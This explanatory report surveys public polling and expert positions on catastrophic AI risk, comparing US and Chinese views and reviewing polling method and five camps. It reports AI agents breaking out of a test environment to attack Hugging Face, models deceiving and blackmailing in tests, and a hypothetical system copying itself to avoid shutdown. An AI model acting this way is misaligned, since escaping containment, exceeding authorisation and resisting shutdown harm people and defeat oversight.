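# Who Worries About AI, and Where: Public and Expert Positions on AI Risk in the United States and Abroad

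## What the debate is about and how opinion is measured

The debate over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction, how likely that is, and what governments and companies should do about it. Researchers, company heads, politicians and campaigners debate these questions, and since 2023 pollsters have regularly asked the public versions of them. Participants range from people who want AI built faster, because they think delay means lost lives and wealth, to people who expect a machine more capable than humans to kill everyone.

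Americans and Chinese seem to view AI risk very differently. In mid-September 2026, 63% of Americans told Politico's pollsters that AI could destroy humanity one day, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, found mostly indifference in the Chinese AI industry that same month. Engineers and safety specialists there told her they knew of the existential risks but regarded loss of control, for now, as a specifically American problem. An editorial in Global Times, a tabloid controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, was harsher, describing a prominent American proposal to slow down as a "Cold War playbook" against China, as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reported.

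A poll of the American public, interviews with Chinese engineers and a party newspaper's editorial concern different people and different questions, so they are not enough to show that fear of AI is peculiar to the United States.

### Five terms

*Existential risk* is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but a wave of hacking that shut hospitals for a month would not. People often blur this distinction in public debate. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from the American AI company Anthropic in September 2026, mentioned both a new virus and a hacking spree when challengers asked him how AI would end humanity. GZERO Media, a publisher on world politics, replied that hacking and misuse of AI could cause crises and loss of life, but that this falls far short of the end of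 civilisation.

*Superintelligence* means an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A single system that outperformed the best biologists at biology and the best strategists at running election campaigns would be much closer.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems, which may speed up progress. Suppose a model takes six months to design and train its successor, and the successor takes only three months to do the same. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that forecasts of recursive self-improvement combine a view about AI's direction with a view about speed and scale. Someone can accept that AI will do more and more AI research and still doubt that this will lead to runaway acceleration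 within a few years.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. For example, a company might try to shut down a misbehaving system and find that it has already copied itself onto rented computers that nobody can trace.

*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. GZERO Media reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at around 10%. Someone who gives the same outcome a 10% chance by 2100 holds a much milder view. Someone who also counts permanent loss of control as doom should give a higher number than a person with the same beliefs who counts only deaths. Comparing two people's p(doom) is therefore of little use without checking which outcome and time span each has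 in mind.

### What it means to call the debate American

The statement that "the debate is American" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Public concern about AI means the worry that ordinary people report in polls. To check whether it is highest in the United States, pollsters have to ask comparable samples in many countries the same question, carefully translated, at about the same time. Polls of Americans alone, however many or alarming, cannot show this because they contain no comparison with other countries.

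It may instead mean that the organised debate is based in the United States, where most of the researchers, companies, campaigners and officials who argue about catastrophic risk live and work. Polls don't measure this, but lists of authors and signatories, organisations' addresses and budgets, and attendance at meetings can. Differences in language can distort these counts. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued that China is further along with recursive self-improvement than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms, according to a Bloomberg columnist in Mint. A search for the English phrase would miss their work.

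Or it may mean that the policy argument is about American interests, which one can judge only by reading the reasons people give. Thompson's *The five most important debates in AI right now* puts the sale of advanced chips to China first and frames the question as whether such sales make America stronger or weaker, which is an argument about national advantage. Global Times accused the United States of making its proposal in order to curb China's AI development. Even if the accusation is entirely right about the proposal, the danger of human extinction would still apply to China. The same editorial warned that shutting China out would raise the "risks of loss of control" worldwide.

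Some of what Chinese engineers say fits none of these claims. Mint reported that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies were debating. His remark concerns where the hazard is now, and it would no longer apply if Chinese models caught up.

### From a philosophy book to the front page

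Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought worries about AI to general readers in 2014 with *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine much more intelligent than people might be impossible to stop if it pursued a badly chosen goal. Most people first encountered the subject in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March, an open letter called for laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May, researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

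In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had worked together during the tests, according to a report on the Politico poll in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*. Lin says agents from Chinese laboratories were also among those behind that summer's security breaches.

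Coxon then resigned in September, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of a slower pace. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX endorsed it. President Trump dismissed it two days later, but that month he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The debate has remained active since. In October, 64% of Americans polled by the Associated Press and NORC said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). By November, much of the American discussion was about recursive self-improvement. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, guessed that AI accounted for most of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, perhaps 80%, while sceptics pointed to diminishing returns in AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an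 intelligence explosion?* covers both arguments. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, noted that by early December Amodei had published a second essay, this time with a five-part outline for legislation.

Media outlets also continued to dispute which country was afraid of AI. A New York Times opinion piece predicted that China would have its own "freak out" over AI. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* replied that there was no sign of one in China and that only America was having one.

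### How pollsters measure opinion

Pollsters infer what a whole population thinks from one or two thousand people, so how those people are recruited matters a lot. In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. For the December 2025 survey reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, pollsters drew 1,001 registered voters at random from a national voter file and reached them by landline, mobile phone or text message. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a probability-based online panel, in which researchers recruit members at random and interview them over the internet.

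An *opt-in panel* consists of people who volunteered to take surveys. YouGov, which works mainly from such a panel, interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and weighted their answers by gender, age, race, education and vote in 2024. If graduates make up 40% of the sample but 35% of the country, for example, each graduate's answer counts as 35/40, or 0.875, of an answer, and everyone else's counts as slightly more than one. Weighting corrects imbalances only in the traits that the pollster has measured, and people who volunteer for online surveys may well differ from other people in how they feel about computers.

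The *margin of error* is the range within which chance alone would usually move a result if pollsters repeated the survey with a fresh random sample. For a share p and a sample of n people, at the customary 95% level, it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 1,001 people and a share of 50%, the calculated margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, in line with the ±3 that Fox News reports. For CBS's 2,051 people it is 2.2 points, but CBS reports ±2.5. Weighting usually explains such a gap, because when some answers count for more than others, the sample is only as precise as a smaller one, here of roughly 1,500 people. Margins are larger for subgroups. If half of the 1,001 voters in the Fox News survey were Republicans, the margin for Republicans alone would be 4.4 points, and a five-point difference between the parties could easily be due to chance. For an opt-in panel, the margin also depends on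 the assumption that the volunteers, once weighted, answer as a random sample would.

The margin of error also does not account for people who never answer. The *response rate* is the share of those invited who complete the survey, and a low rate can bias the results when people's willingness to answer is related to their opinion. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 AI researchers fear a catastrophe, and 30% of them reply but only 10% of the others do. The survey then collects 60 fearful answers and 80 others, so the fearful share appears to be 43% instead of 20%, and inviting more researchers would not correct the error if the response rates stayed the same.

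Surveys that ask for a probability can report the *median* or the *mean*, and a headline that gives only one of them can mislead. If five experts put their p(doom) at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 21.6%, and 18 of those percentage points come from one person. The median is a better guide to the typical expert, but it would stay at 5% even if the most worried expert moved from 90% to 11%, so it doesn't show how alarmed the minority is.

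### Why wording matters so much

Question wording probably causes more confusion in this subject than sampling does. The table gives four American results on AI and human extinction, taken from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

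| Source and date of poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Android Central, 2025 | It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Axios, July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% in each party |

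The polls differ in date and in whom they covered, so differences in wording may not explain all of the variation in their results. Still, the shares are higher when the question asks what could happen than when it asks what is likely. The highest figure is also the oldest, from three years before the Hugging Face attack. Depending on which two polls are compared, fear could appear to have risen or fallen sharply.

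People can also agree with such a statement without being very concerned about it. In Jain's survey of 3,008 registered voters, only 6% named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI.

The Quinnipiac survey allows a cleaner comparison, because the same people answered both kinds of question. It found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 73% were concerned about human survival. The daily-life question asks people to weigh harm against good, whereas the survival question counts anyone who is even "somewhat" concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, so these figures don't establish that more Americans fear extinction than everyday harm. Only 38% were "very concerned" about survival, well below the 53% who expected more harm than good in daily life. Differences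 in how many people gave no opinion also widen the gap, with 13% giving none on daily life and about 2% on survival. Among those who did answer, the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 14.

People who worry about survival may fear human misuse of AI rather than loss of control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents.

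The same difficulty affects comparisons between countries. More than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited in Qian's *China’s AI optimism isn’t what it seems*. This question is close to Quinnipiac's about daily life, so it doesn't show how far apart the two countries are on extinction. A respondent can expect more good than harm from AI and still think there is a one-in-twenty chance that it ends in disaster. Similarly, 73% of Americans are concerned about survival and only 53% expect more everyday harm than good, so at least 20% are concerned about survival without expecting more everyday harm than good. Qian doubts that the Chinese figure measures enthusiasm, arguing that optimism and fear can look identical from the outside in a population that lived through the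 mass layoffs of the 1990s.

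## The range of positions, from enthusiasm to alarm

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists at opposite ends of the range. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's systems, thinks it is effectively zero.

Their disagreement, and that of the many people in between, depends largely on factual beliefs about how fast AI's capabilities will grow, whether developers can achieve *alignment* (getting an AI system to do what people intend) by trial and error, and whether society has time to adapt. The table gives the usual beliefs for five positions. It simplifies, and several of the people discussed below hold parts of two.

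| Position | Growth of capability | Alignment by trial and error | Time to adapt | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Fast, and welcome | Works, as with other machines | Enough; delay costs more | Faster development, few rules |
| Normal-technology view | Quick in the laboratory, slow in use | Works, because adoption is gradual | Decades | Stronger institutions and defences |
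| Present-harm critics | Exaggerated | Existing faults already go uncorrected | People are suffering harm now | Rules for today's systems |
| Pacing advocates | Fast and speeding up | Works if developers slow down | Too little at the present pace | Slower development, outside checks |
| Halt advocates | Fast enough to overtake any safeguard | Fails, because one mistake could be the last | None once superintelligence exists | A stop to work towards superintelligence |

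### Accelerationists

Marc Andreessen, a Californian venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, published the best-known case for speed, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023. He argues that new technology has been the main source of human welfare and that AI will continue the pattern. He concludes that slowing AI down leads to deaths it would have prevented, which he calls a form of murder. In a June 2023 essay, he had argued that AI is code that people write, own and run, and that it makes no sense to expect it to turn on its makers because evolution never shaped it to fight for survival.

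The point about lost lives is serious, and some people who want a slowdown accept it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Suppose AI would save 30 million lives a year, roughly half of all deaths in the world. A two-year delay would then lead to 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. That is about 0.7% of everyone alive, so the delay would save lives in expectation if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Accelerationists who accept this arithmetic need to believe either that the risk is tiny or that waiting would do little to reduce it.

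Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, dismisses as nonsense the warning that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). In a podcast interview in January 2026, he said that talk of the end of the world frightens people away from the investment that would make AI safer. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, worries instead that too few people will control the technology. His remedy is a personal superintelligence for billions of people, according to Parekh (2026, *AI*), who compared fourteen published positions. President Trump wrote that all AI needs is a strong and smart president, GZERO Media reported.

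The July attack on Hugging Face seems to weaken Andreessen's argument about survival. Amodei says the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of their group while attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. So a system can apparently do harm without any instinct to preserve itself. Accelerationists can answer that the damage was minimal, which Amodei accepts, and that engineers can work on the fault now that they know about it.

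### The normal-technology view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named this view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. Their main premise is that inventing a method is much quicker than getting organisations to change how they work. Factories took nearly forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and routines around them. People adopt new tools even more slowly where mistakes can kill, as in medicine. They infer that even very capable AI would change the economy over decades, which would give people time to find and correct its faults.

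Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition forces companies to be reckless. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo prospered while its rival Cruise collapsed after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. They want governments to invest in resilience, such as better defences against hacking. They think restricting who may build AI would be worse, because it would concentrate power in a few companies.

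Parekh made a historical argument of the same kind in September 2026. He points out that machines surpassed people at flight in 1903, at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and that people responded with licences, air traffic control and seat belts. People wrote those rules years after the machines came into use, once they knew what went wrong. GZERO Media compared the current alarm with old panics about printing, radio and television. Its writer still expects AI to be the most transformational technology of the era, and wants an independent international body to contain its risks, much as central banks contain financial risks.

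One objection is that the Hugging Face attack didn't depend on adoption, since no hospital or bank had to install the agents first. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. That self-improvement happens inside a few companies, so the slow habits of other organisations don't delay it.

The reply is that people did adapt. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-outs that summer and said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Engineers have usually learned this way, and it works as long as each failure is small enough to learn from. The more worried camps doubt that every AI failure will be that small.

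LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are sceptics of other kinds, though commentators often group them with this view. LeCun thinks the language models that companies are now scaling up won't lead to human-level intelligence. In Parekh's comparison, he is the one who thinks the harm comes from stories of doom, and he recommends a different research path and open science. Marcus also considers language models unreliable, yet he signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and has long argued for strict regulation. He worries about what companies and governments will do with systems that don't work well. So people who doubt that AI will advance quickly don't necessarily favour light regulation.

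### Present-harm critics

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, think the debate is about the wrong subject. They became widely known through *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper they wrote with two colleagues about the biases and costs of large language models. When signatories of the 2023 letter asked for a pause, the four replied that AI's harms are already here and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They asked regulators for transparency, accountability and protection for exploited workers. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who predict doom and people who predict abundance both exaggerate what the software can do.

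*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes a more detailed case against extinction fears. They accept that flawed AI could kill millions, for instance if a government connected it to nuclear weapons. They also accept that a superintelligence could conceivably cause extinction, but consider this extremely unlikely. In the past, they say, one species has wiped out another by taking its resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and AI does none of these. It relies on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and could do without them only if machines ran the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories. Each step towards such an economy would be a visible "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

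Their strongest reason is that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and researchers have limited time, so making extinction a global priority would take effort away from addressing surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs. They compare the demand for priority with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal damnation makes belief in God rational. Such a calculation multiplies how bad an outcome is by its probability, so an infinitely bad outcome outweighs every ordinary problem at any probability above zero.

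This comparison works only if the probability is tiny. A 10% chance of losing eight billion lives is an expected loss of 800 million lives, which is serious even without assuming an infinite loss. Richards and colleagues suspect that most AI researchers don't really believe in such odds, because they carry on with their work. But there is another explanation. Coxon, the engineer who resigned from Anthropic, says his former colleagues understand the danger and continue because they expect less responsible people to build the technology otherwise.

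An AI system might also get around the checkpoints by persuading people to build things on its behalf. Richards and colleagues respond that society should teach people to resist manipulation by AI, as it already does with fraudulent emails. The July agents attacked computers but came nowhere near running a mine or a chip factory, so the physical checkpoints remain intact.

The point about attention doesn't depend on the odds, but it matters more for some remedies than for others. In one of the essay's examples, limits on publishing AI models might reduce the risk of losing control but make it harder to inspect AI or prevent monopolies. Keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, another example, would serve both camps.

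### Pacing advocates

Dario Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything, and he writes that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show the relevant faults, and he argues that researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability.

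Amodei gives two reasons for urgency: recursive self-improvement has begun, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of badly aligned agents will do. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet through a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His essay of September 2026 proposes three steps:

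1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts work in each leading AI company with access like that of employees, check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. **Democratic coordination.** AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would need government support because of legal obstacles.
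3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

None of this would stop companies from training new models. In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His outline for legislation consists of risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI.

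Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the September essay and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Musk's proposal is much weaker, because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing and withholding a product from customers would not have prevented it.

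Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for restraint six days before Amodei did. In a post titled *An Alien Mind*, he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies share safety standards (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*). He attributed the difficulty to AI being "grown more than designed", The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’* reported. Developers repeat a simple optimisation step on an enormous scale, and they can't assume the resulting system follows human principles. Three days before the post, OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra, which it described as its most capable model.

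Critics attack the plan from two sides. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators can be independent without the force of law. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but governments require banks to have those supervisors. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would soon apply to join the company they are checking, while evaluators earning the same amount would depend on the industry's own funders. He thinks the arrangement would resemble the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

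There was already some evidence that voluntary access has limits. Shortly before the September essay, Anthropic disclosed that it had not given its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security organisations outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute (Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*). Amodei's answer to the general complaint, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is that companies should set standards while legislation proceeds, because laws take time and AI moves quickly. Karpf wrote before the November essay, which proposes writing embedded evaluators into law and so meets part of his objection.

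The other criticism comes from people more alarmed than Amodei. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that careful work can make the risk very small. Anthropic's strategy is to lead the field and pull its rivals towards better safety practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that a leading company also pulls its rivals towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but he defends the strategy by pointing to Anthropic's record, which Mowshowitz considers mixed.

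### Halt advocates

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, argue for stopping work on superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their starting point is close to Pachocki's. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. They draw a parallel with human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who had many children, yet people went on to invent contraception. They argue that a superintelligence would pursue whatever goals it ended up with, and would probably take the energy and materials that people need to live.

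Unlike the pacing advocates, Yudkowsky and Soares believe there will be no second attempt. Engineers can learn from a bridge collapse because they are still alive to build the next bridge. If an AI system is able to defeat humanity, people will have no chance to learn from the first serious error in its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, however careful the company.

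Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the same institute have drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would halt dangerous advances in capability and leave people free to use today's safe applications. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for delaying superintelligence, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. US Senator Bernie Sanders said in September that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Fortune reported.

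Amodei's remark about the bacteria suggests the best objection to a complete halt, which is that researchers can learn about alignment only from systems capable enough to show the problem, and they learn something from each new generation. In controlled tests at Anthropic, for example, models have behaved deceptively and resorted to blackmail in simulated environments, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*. A halt would end the supply of new evidence. Halt advocates can reply that researchers still have plenty to study in existing models, and that a correction that works on a system people can switch off may not work on one they can't. The objection that China would carry on regardless raises separate questions about rivalry and verification.

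### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Coxon is harder to place than newspapers suggested when they treated him as a voice for the most alarmed camp. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic knowledge, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that many people at OpenAI did not understand what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood it well but had locked themselves into a race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no right to take on its own (Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*).

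Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. His proposals were more moderate than his warning. He was optimistic about coordination and said incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American companies more realistic. He thought "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" might be necessary, but only to prevent a global race, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. This puts him between the pacing and halt positions. Parekh reports that Coxon, Amodei and Pachocki all signed a statement asking governments to build a brake for self-improving models.

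Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. GZERO Media reported this as "around 10%", which presents a minimum as a central estimate. Hubinger was giving his personal view, and Anthropic has not adopted the number. He also said that the risk from current models is low, so most of the risk he estimates must come from systems that companies build later in the decade.

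Hubinger belongs with the pacing advocates, judging by his actions, since he stayed at Anthropic and said that it was trying its best. But a halt advocate could cite his estimate too, along with his admission that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. That admission is hard to reconcile with Amodei's confidence that people can build AI safely. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger and to differ mainly over whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it.

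### What evidence could settle the disagreement

Field's survey suggests that these beliefs tend to occur together. He questioned 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students about statements such as "future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives". Their answers formed two clusters, which he calls AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The statement that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI received an average of 3.4 out of 5 from respondents who wanted developers to soon build AI better than the best human scientists, and 1.8 from those who never wanted anyone to build it.

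Only 10% of the people Field invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the survey can't show how many experts belong to each cluster. It is better evidence that experts who hold one belief in a cluster tend to hold the others. The least worried respondents knew least about alignment research. Reading it might worry them more, or people who find the danger implausible may not bother to read about it.

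People often draw different conclusions from the same facts about the speed of AI progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that in four years AI has gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He takes this as a sign of what is coming elsewhere. Someone who holds the normal-technology view can accept these facts and reply that software companies are unusually quick to adopt software. That reply would be less convincing if hospitals or government offices changed equally fast. A long stall in AI research would be evidence against Amodei's view.

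Whether trial and error works is harder to test. If researchers developed a correction on a weak model and it still held in much stronger ones over several generations, that would support Amodei, while repeated failures would strengthen the case for a halt. But Yudkowsky and Soares could accept a long run of successes and still say that it proves little about the first system able to resist correction. In their view, nobody should run the decisive test, so the disagreement is unusually hard to resolve.

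Whether society has time to adapt depends on the other two answers and on who has to adapt. Gebru and Bender think time has already run out for the people faulty systems are hurting, and that a forecast about 2030 doesn't change what regulators owe them. This part of their disagreement with the other camps is about priorities, so better measurements of AI would not resolve it.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

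Many critics suspect that AI companies warn about their products because doing so is profitable. Andreessen made this charge in 2023 by comparing the AI debate to American Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because it let them sell illegal alcohol at a profit. He argued that some AI executives were bootleggers who hoped regulation would protect them from new competitors.

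The accusation became more pressing in 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. GZERO Media argued that dramatic claims about a model's power excite investors, and that a slower pace would suit companies already struggling to finance and build data centres. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Quartz had described an earlier Amodei essay as partly a positioning statement.

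Together, these different accusations can explain almost anything a company does. Critics can dismiss a warning as advertising, a request for rules as an attempt to burden rivals, and a slowdown as the result of a shortage of data centres. A better test is to look for behaviour by the company that would be unexpected if its motives were purely commercial.

Coxon left the AI industry altogether and insisted that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he added that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. If they were using fear as a sales technique, one would expect them to express more of it in public. Coxon's account is one man's testimony, though two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with his post. Amodei says that Anthropic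 has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but he is vouching for his own company.

The fear is also older than the companies. Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was. Those who dismiss the danger have financial interests too. Huang sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down, and Andreessen's firm owns shares in AI businesses.

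Commercial interest is therefore a poor guide to whether the danger is real, but it matters a great deal in deciding who should write the rules. Karpf, who draws the same conclusion, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but still wants government agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

### Where the leading voices live and work

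All five positions have prominent advocates in the United States. Those who fear extinction and those who are impatient with that fear are largely based in California. Andreessen, Huang and Zuckerberg work in Silicon Valley, Amodei, Altman and Pachocki run or advise companies in San Francisco, and Yudkowsky and Soares are in Berkeley. Narayanan and Kapoor are at Princeton, and Bender is in Seattle.

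There are important exceptions. The Noema essay against extinction fears has four authors, three of whom work in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern AI and is among the best-known people to warn about it, also works there. Geoffrey Hinton, who shares his concern, is in Toronto. LeCun teaches in New York but has based his new company in Paris. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind from London, supported Amodei's September proposal.

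Where people work is also a poor guide to where they come from. Huang was born in Taiwan, Gebru in Ethiopia and Pachocki in Poland. People who want to work on the most advanced AI often move to the few American companies that build it, and those who come to fear it are then likely to publish their fears from the United States.

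## Surveys and forecasts of experts

The best-known people in the debate are too few and too outspoken to represent AI researchers in general. Since 2016, a research project called AI Impacts has emailed surveys to thousands of these researchers. The surveys are the source of the common claim that AI researchers see a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction.

### Four waves of one survey

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She and her colleagues send it to researchers from any country who have published at leading AI conferences, and they have kept most of the questions the same. One question is when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) will exist. HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents give the year by which they think the chance of HLMI reaches 50%, and others give the chance of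 HLMI by particular years. AI Impacts combines the answers into one forecast.

Another question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2016 survey had only a less specific version, which asked about several long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

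The figures below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the latest wave.

| Wave | Researchers invited | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
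| 2016 | 1,634, from two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% (looser question) |
| 2022 | About 4,300, from two conferences | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | About 20,000, from five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| December 2024 | 19,874, from the same six venues | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 10% (general question) |

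AI Impacts published the last wave in September 2026. Its notice, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 wave was much larger.

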